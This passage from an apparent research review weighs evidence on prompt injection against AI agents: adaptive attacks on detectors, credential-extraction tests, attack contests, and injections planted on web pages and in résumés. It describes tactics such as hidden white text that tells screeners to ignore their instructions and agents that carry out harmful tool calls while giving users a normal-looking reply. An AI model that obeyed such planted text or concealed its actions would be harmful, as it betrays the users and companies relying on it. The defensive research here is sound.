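| Average | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

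Even before the attacker adapted, WARD stopped almost none of the fixed pages. This is probably because it had learned to detect harmful instructions, and these pop-ups contain none. On older pop-ups with an openly harmful purpose, several defences brought the attack success rate close to zero. WARD's failure is therefore mainly an example of distribution shift.

Adaptation mattered most for SnapGuard, which detects injections from screenshots. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages had come from the look of the page rather than the pop-up's text, so its low rates there were partly luck. On browser-use agents, DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, was the hardest defence to beat, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

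Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. They measured false alarms using versions of the same pop-ups with a legitimate notice and no harmful link, along with harmless pop-ups from an older benchmark.

| | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, computer-use | 91.5% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeed, browser-use | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harmless versions flagged, computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
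| Harmless versions flagged, browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| Older harmless pop-ups flagged, computer-use | 0% | 45.6% |
| Older harmless pop-ups flagged, browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Cao and colleagues had reported that WARD flagged only about 0.25% of the steps in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but a company couldn't expect such a low rate from the retrained version on sites with ordinary login notices. The drop to 0% also shows only that the detector learned to stop a known set of attacks, because the success rates before retraining are those for the fixed pages. An attacker who adapted to the new version might still get through.

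Zhang and colleagues also reused the adapted pages, unchanged, against agents built on two other models. The pages succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the model and the type of agent. An attacker could therefore search for effective pages using one agent, then use them against another without ever querying the second agent during the search. But the fixed pages already worked about 90% of the time on the original undefended agents, so the search may have contributed little to these high rates.

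### Filtering for known secrets

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, gave their attacker far more tries. They put three credentials in a system prompt and had a language model try to extract them by direct injection, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The attacker saw the responses and built on the five best attempts from each round. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, one with no defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and target.

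They scored each response by searching it for exact matches. Each secret added 0.30 to the score, the bot's name 0.10, and each copied passage of at least seven words 0.05. The table shows how long each defence lasted before a response scored 0.9 or more, which requires all three secrets or nearly everything else in the prompt.

| Defence | Attempts before a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter with patterns and a language-model judge | About 390 |
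| Rules against revealing credentials | About 490 |
| Tags around the user's text | About 840 |
| Stated priorities for instructions | About 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | About 2,770 |
| All of these together | Not reached in 5,000 |
| Output filter alone | Not reached in three runs of 5,000 |
| All of these plus the output filter | Not reached in three runs of 5,000 |

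Short tests would have missed most of this. After 250 attempts, the worst leak past the doubled security rules scored 0.05, but with more attempts the worst score reached 0.95. The input filter, the closest of these defences to a commercial guardrail, failed first. The counts for the weaker defences appear to come from one run each, so the exact order in which they failed may be partly chance.

Deep and colleagues conclude that only the output filter held. It blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt, and it had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the total may refer to each configuration separately.) But the filter and the scoring both look for exact matches, so a response that disclosed a secret in another form would have passed the filter and counted as safe, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore shows that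 the filter's code worked and that the attacker's prompts couldn't stop it from blocking exact matches, but information may still have leaked in other forms.

The combination without the output filter did better than their conclusion suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but its highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so it didn't reveal a complete credential either. Deep and most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

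The method works for credentials because the company knows the exact text it wants to protect, though it would be safer to keep them out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues advise. The email assistant is harder to protect because its developer can't list every confidential sentence in a user's inbox, and the assistant has to quote some of those sentences to the user. A filter on the written answer also can't stop a tool call that forwards the messages. The test didn't include indirect injection.

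For agents, the closest equivalent is a set of fixed rules for tool calls, enforced in ordinary code.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, they included an attack tailored to the defence, meant to make the language model that writes Progent's rules permit a harmful call. Progent's developers had already attacked the same component with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The later test independently repeated theirs with a weaker model.

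| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average. In the office suite, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the other two settings test Progent. Across those two, the average success rate was 6.4% for the standard attack and about 4% for the adaptive one.

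Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording aimed at the model that writes the rules made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They did not check this by running the adaptive attack on an agent without Progent, so the attack's low success rate could mean that Progent is hard to beat or that the attack was weak.

Their attack was also a single handwritten template. It used knowledge of the defence, but they didn't revise it in response to results. Against most of the detectors, Nasr and colleagues' search used knowledge of the defence, feedback and many tries, so comparing 2.6% with more than 90% isn't a fair way to judge the two kinds of defence. Narisetty and colleagues say much the same, and call for stronger attacks on both Progent and CaMeL. They propose next testing an attack that reaches its goal using only the actions the rules already allow.

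## How real attacks compare with the test sets

Researchers wrote most of the attacks in detector benchmarks, so a good score may only show that a detector recognises the kind of text researchers write. Other evidence about attackers comes from public competitions, from text that people have planted in websites and documents, and from flaws and incidents in real products. But competition organisers choose the target and pay for successful attacks, people searching for planted text mostly find the phrases they search for, and a report of a flaw doesn't show that a criminal ever used it.

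### From password games to an email assistant

The early contests tested direct injection. In HackAPrompt (2023), participants produced more than 600,000 attacks meant to make a model abandon its task and print a set phrase. In Gandalf, players tried to get a password from a chatbot that the security company Lakera had protected with instructions and classifiers. Tensor Trust players wrote instructions to guard their own accounts and tried to break into other players' accounts.

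Players in these games typed their attacks directly into the chatbot. Attacking an email assistant from outside is harder, because the assistant has to find the attacker's email, the detector has to miss it, and the model has to call the right tool with the right details. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that included all these steps. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, 208,095 of them distinct.

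For each submission, a participant wrote an email to a simulated user. The user then gave the assistant a fixed request, such as to summarise the ten latest emails. At most levels, the participant won if the assistant sent a particular word to a particular address. At the fourth and last level, the assistant had to send a profit forecast found in another email. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, both small models.

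Participants knew how each defence worked. After every attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it and whether the assistant had called the tool correctly. They couldn't see the assistant's reply, its instructions or the exact name of the tool. They still got more feedback than a real attacker usually would, and they faced no penalty for failed attempts.

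### Results by defence

The table compares the defences. The second column gives the share of teams that solved the profit-forecast level with GPT-4o-mini, out of those that tried it. The third gives the average number of attempts that successful teams needed, across all levels. For the fourth and fifth, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed every email that had made the assistant call the tool. The last column shows false alarms on 1,000 real Enron emails.

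| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shields) | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker, Phi-3 version | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
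| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | – | 10.0% |

The text classifier, a Microsoft product, was the easiest detector to beat on every measure. Microsoft employees helped run the contest and had no obvious reason to make it look weak. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the classifier did poorly because real emails often contain instructions and many successful attacks read like ordinary messages between coworkers.

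The average number of attempts is only a rough guide, because the number varied enormously between teams. The average also leaves out teams that never succeeded, so it understates how hard the stronger defences were to break.

Each detector alone flagged fewer than 6% of the legitimate Enron emails, but a company that blocked every email flagged by any detector would lose 10% of its legitimate mail. The replay set the thresholds of the classifier and TaskTracker at 0.99. The false-alarm figures may come from different thresholds, so a row's detection and false-alarm rates may not describe the same settings.

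Fewer than 1% of the first phase's submissions succeeded completely. Of the submissions that no detector flagged, 4% made the assistant call the tool, compared with 19% of flagged submissions. Disguising an attack may therefore make it less persuasive to the model. If so, multiplying a detector's miss rate by the general success rate of attacks overestimates the danger. But the unflagged group also included emails that participants had sent only to probe the defences, and all the emails sent to levels that had spotlighting but no detector. Both would lower the group's success rate.

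For the second phase, the organisers updated the detectors, added defensive instructions, and blocked attacks resembling those from the first phase. Nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which change helped, because the organisers made them all at once. The second phase was also shorter and attracted fewer new participants.

When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks unchanged on newer models, the attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time on GPT-5 and 32% on Meta-SecAlign. On earlier agent benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. The replayed attacks had almost certainly worked on another model already, which makes them a harder test than an unselected set. All of them were designed to make the agent send an email, so the results don't show how it would handle other kinds of harm.

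### Contests with many agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan. During one month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A test set of only direct attacks would therefore have missed the more effective type. These rates are per session, and a participant could try several messages in each session. Only about 3% of individual attempts succeeded.

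Gray Swan followed this with a contest devoted to indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the agent's reply. In one, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

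The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since succeeded by newer models. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants showed little sign of running out of working attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to cause. A real attacker would first have to find this out. But the bound doesn't cover attackers who keep trying or who spread an attack over several turns.

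A few people can also heavily influence such a data set. One participant wrote all 63 variants of a template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A detector trained on the contest data might learn to recognise that person's style. Prizes affect the attacks too. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, which gave participants a reason to cut words that a real attacker might keep.

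Some attacks carry over from one application to another. Lambda, a cloud-computing company that ran a contest with researchers at Berkeley, grouped 1,433 winning attacks by similarity. Its *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that a false claim of a manager's approval could get past an expenses agent, and much the same trick could inflate an order placed by a supply agent. This suggests that a varied test set needs different methods of persuasion as well as different industries.

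The contests above used simulated environments. Gray Swan repeated its indirect-injection contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also started a bug bounty that targets agent software that companies use in production. Reflection, which develops Beam, helps pay for the bounty and calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

### Injections on public web pages

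People also plant injections on the web outside organised contests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. It found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections through automatic grouping and manual checks. Many of the others came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

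The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 12 million false alarms on the same archive. The true number of injections is probably higher, because the search could only find the chosen phrases.

Most of the injections came from the people who ran the sites. To study the injections' goals, Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 more, found through two search engines for internet-connected servers. One injection can have several goals, so the counts below overlap.

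| Goal | Injections (of 15,387) |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Identify automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further goal | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most attempts at disruption were instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers. A site owner might add them to spoil the data that AI companies collect from the site. They are still injections for someone whose assistant reads the page, but the likely result is a bad summary rather than a stolen password.

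About half the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display headers, and an agent that receives only the page's text never sees them. Other injections were in comments in the page's code or in text hidden from human visitors. Agent benchmarks usually put the attack where the agent must read it.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked when a model summarised a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. This suggests that reducing a web page to plain text can remove useful protection.

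### A 32% rise from an unknown starting point

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. Software first looked for common injection phrases, then Google's Gemini model classified each suspicious text by purpose, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, but they were mostly crude and some looked like experiments.

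Google reports that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. With only two dates, it is also hard to tell whether the rise is a trend or the result of a few site owners adding the same text to many pages.

Google's findings on goals broadly agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues, but both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases, so they could easily have missed the same injections. The security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint sells security products and Google sells AI agents and security services, so both have a commercial interest in the threat. This makes Google's finding that the attacks were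 unsophisticated somewhat more credible.

Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, most social media, and all private email. An attacker targeting one company's assistant would probably send the injection by email.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants have a reason to influence AI systems, and recruitment companies have many of their documents. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, published examples from résumés on the site. Applicants had used tiny white text to hide instructions telling an AI system to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend the applicant. Many of the phrases had been circulating online.

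These instructions are similar to benchmark attacks, but they may not be typical of what applicants hide. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector looked for text that a computer could extract but a person couldn't easily see, then used a language model to judge whether the text seemed intended to manipulate the screening.

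The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. More than 90% of these contained only hidden material such as lists of skills or invented experience, with no instructions. A keyword list can improve an applicant's score without telling the model to do anything, so it falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection. Counting only résumés with hidden instructions gives an estimate of about 140, or seven in every 10,000.

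Hiding text in résumés is also older than AI screening. In one of the two data sets, the share of résumés with hidden text was already 0.6% to 0.8% between 2019 and 2023, probably because applicants wanted to influence ordinary keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025, although the paper's abstract says the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the other data set, the estimated number of résumés with hidden text rose because more people were applying.

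Zhang and colleagues also tested three published detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. The table gives numbers calculated from their precision and recall.

| Detector | Résumés with hidden text caught (of 100) | Other résumés flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| Prompt Guard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | more than 9,000 |

PromptArmor and Prompt Guard missed nearly everything, mostly because a list of skills doesn't contain the kind of instruction they look for. DataSentinel flagged almost every résumé, much as it had flagged most clean documents in LongPIBench. Better detection of instructions wouldn't solve this problem, so a recruiter needs to compare the visible page with the extracted text, as the new detectors do.

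HireEZ uses those detectors in its product and one of the researchers works there, so the company has an interest in showing that existing tools fail. Both new detectors had already flagged all 100 positive examples, so the test can't fairly compare the old detectors with the new ones.

### Disclosed flaws and criminal use

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), one of the best-known flaws in a commercial AI assistant, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Microsoft assigned the CVE number in 2025 and described the flaw as an information-disclosure vulnerability. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email containing an injection. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite EchoLeak as a reason for choosing email for their contest. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown in 2024 how an injection could make Copilot leak personal information.

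These cases show that the attack was possible in a product people used at work, which a simulation cannot prove. They are not evidence that criminals stole anyone's data this way, because a vulnerability identifier only records a flaw and a demonstration only shows what a researcher managed to do.

The clearest evidence of real use comes from people seeking a personal advantage. Besides the job applicants and website owners, some researchers used prompt injection in 2025 to influence peer review of their papers. The web and résumé studies published in 2026 confirm many more attempts, but they counted planted text and didn't check whether it changed anyone's decision or caused a theft.

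The lack of confirmed thefts in these studies is weak evidence that none have happened. Dziemian and colleagues showed that an agent can take a harmful action and then give the user a normal-looking answer. A victim might notice the missing money or leaked file without connecting it to an email the assistant had read. Companies also have little reason to publish such incidents if they can fix them quietly.

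### Where the test sets differ from planted attacks

| | Agent benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Web pages | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Harmful tool call | Send an email or leak a figure | Mostly disrupt or deter AI systems | Get a better assessment |
| Effort | A few templates for many cases | Often many attempts with feedback | Widely reused templates | Keyword lists or copied phrases |
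| Wording | Usually an explicit instruction | Explicit commands and ordinary work email | Explicit override in nearly every case found | Mostly no instruction |
| Placement | Text the agent must read | Subject or body of an email | Headers and hidden page code | Tiny or invisible text |

Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the web injections. The attacks in LLMail-Inject were more varied: the 20 largest groups of similar attacks each had only about 1,000 to 3,000 of the more than 200,000 prompts. A detector that learned a few dozen patterns could therefore catch nearly all the known web injections but still miss many of the attacks that people wrote for the contest.

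The way researchers search also affects what they find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task, but they had searched for phrases associated with such overrides. Their search would probably have missed an injection worded as a polite request. When Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden text instead of particular phrases, most of what they found contained no instruction. Explicit commands may well be common on the web, but searching for them can't show how common other kinds of injected text are.

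LLMail-Inject participants sometimes wrote in several languages. The web searches appear to have relied on English phrases, so they provide little evidence about how often people plant injections in other languages.

### Why crude attacks are common

Crude injections take almost no effort. A website owner can add one line to the server's settings that sends an injection with every page, and a job applicant can copy a sentence from social media. They lose very little if the injection fails, so they have no reason to spend days improving it.

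Google argues that injection often wasn't worth the trouble for more skilled criminals, because the attacks were difficult and AI systems couldn't reliably carry out harmful actions even when an injection worked. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work. This prediction is reasonable, but the 32% increase alone is not strong evidence for it.

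Targeted attacks are also harder to count. A fraudster who wants to redirect one company's payments needs to reach only that company, perhaps with a single email. That email would never appear in a public archive, and if the company's detector missed it, it wouldn't be in the log of blocked attacks either. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the classifier missed about 40% of the attacks that had made the assistant call its tool, so a log of the attacks it caught would have left out many of the most effective ones.

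Even an accurate count of attacks wouldn't measure the risk, because attacks differ in how often they succeed and how much damage they do:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The numbers below are invented.

| Type of attack | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied injections | 10,000 | 0.1% | $50 | $500 |
| Targeted injections | 20 | 5% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

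A filter that stopped every copied injection and none of the targeted ones would catch 99.8% of the attacks in this company's traffic but prevent only about 0.25% of the expected loss. Even a test on the company's real traffic could therefore be misleading.

Attackers can also turn crude injections into better ones. In the BrowseSafe++ test, injections taken mostly from live websites rarely worked unmodified, but after automated revision they succeeded more than half the time against six of the seven agents. The low success rate of injections now on the web is therefore a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve by revising them.
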